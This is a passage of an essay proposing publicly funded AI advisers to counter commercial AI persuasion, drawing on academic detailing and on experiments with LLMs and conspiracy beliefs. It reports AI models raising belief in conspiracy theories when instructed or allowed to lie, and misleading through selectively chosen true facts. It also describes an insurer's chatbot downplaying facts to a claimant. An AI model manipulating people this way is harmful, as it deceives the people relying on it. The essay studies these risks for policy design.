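| **Second experiment (903 people)** | |
| Answered their reasons with evidence | 14.6 |
| Sent one tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
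| Talked about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than six or seven points, so being open about the aim may weaken the effect somewhat. But most of it remains, so a public adviser could announce whose side it is on. The method also doesn't seem to depend on people believing they are talking to an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that it works when they think they are talking to a human.

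The single message retained an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. Avorn and Soumerai's leaflets may have failed because they were the same for every doctor and the doctors weren't paid to read them. A tailored letter might be a cheap substitute for a visit if people read it.

### The same method spreads false beliefs

Academic detailing took its methods from salespeople, and an AI that corrects false beliefs can just as easily promote them. In Costello and colleagues' experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, an AI that was allowed to lie raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People thought the AI promoting the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information.

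Three leading models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. So whoever controls a public adviser could reverse its effect by changing a few lines of instructions, unless the developer had built the model to resist.

Requiring accuracy would help but wouldn't be enough. An AI told to use only true claims still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The insurer's agent did the same when he played down the second operation.

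The results for what people post were more encouraging. After an AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguing for a theory increased such posts much less, or not at all. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

### Who would pay for it, and who would run it?

Suppose a state offered the young woman a conversation with a public AI adviser before she signed the insurer's release. The state might not be neutral. If its Medicaid programme had paid for her treatment, it could claim part of her settlement, so it would gain if she held out for more.

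A levy on companies that use AI to persuade customers would be a better source of money for the service than the annual budget. Vermont already charges drug manufacturers a fee that helps pay for its academic detailing. The law should fix the levy for several years, so that neither an offended industry nor a new government could close the service as easily as Australia closed its own. Universities could run the service under contract, as they did in the first trials, with one group deciding what the evidence supports and another designing the conversations. If several universities ran rival services, a mistake or bias in one would be less likely to reach everybody.

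The service's neutrality also needs testing. The service should publish its instructions and its main claims, and let insurers and patients' groups challenge both. Testers could check whether it ever advises people to accept a fair offer. The state shouldn't call an adviser neutral if it always tells people to refuse. Such an adviser would in effect be a lawyer for claimants, though that may still be worth paying for.

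### When nobody agrees on the evidence

A public AI is most justified in persuading people when good evidence supports one answer, as it did against propoxyphene. But an AI can also persuade before such evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations about events that were still developing, including the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even though the AI had no large body of corrective evidence to draw on.

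This is useful if the theories are false, but early official accounts are sometimes wrong. In the experiments with uncertain participants, an automated fact-check rated 91% of their theories false and 2% true. At that rate, a million such theories would include about 20,000 true ones, and an AI that argued against them all would be arguing against those too. While investigators are still gathering facts, a public AI should therefore explain what they know, what they don't and what would settle the matter, and leave the conclusion open.

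It should be even more careful when its sponsor has a stake in the belief. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI correct inaccurate claims in conversations with Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election, and their confidence in their claims fell. But if a government ran the same conversations about the election that had put it in office, its opponents would have good reason to object, and a government that had cheated could use the same tool. Such work is better left to universities or news organisations that the government can't instruct.

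On questions of value, such as how much risk the young woman should accept, the public AI could help her understand what each choice involves, but it should not try to persuade her to make either one.

### Would it work against a superhumanly persuasive AI?

Counter-visits depend most on having a visitor as skilled as the persuader. A public AI could probably match the systems measured so far, since both sides can use the same models. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims cut belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. The conditions favoured correction, because the first AI was no longer arguing and the researchers had told people that it had misled them. If a stronger system were built, the public would need a model about as strong to counter it, and the company with the best one might not offer it.

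A public AI could match a commercial AI's speed and reach, which human visitors can't, but getting people's attention would be harder. Drug companies already combine visits with digital contact, and *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* concludes that the personal relationship still has the most influence on what doctors intend to prescribe. A friendly commercial chatbot that people use every day would have a similar advantage over a public one they had never used.

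A reply can work even if the commercial persuader isn't accountable, so this safeguard could help even against an anonymous system, provided someone knew what it was telling people. But the public AI must be accountable, because it would be a powerful persuader itself.

People also have to be willing to listen to an independent adviser. Most doctors let the pharmacists in, but the doctors were busy professionals receiving a visitor from a medical school. The insurer's chatbot could warn the young woman that the state's adviser only wants to recover the state's hospital bill, and that might be true. Offering her a talk with the adviser as a standard step before she signs would make it harder for the chatbot to talk her out of it.
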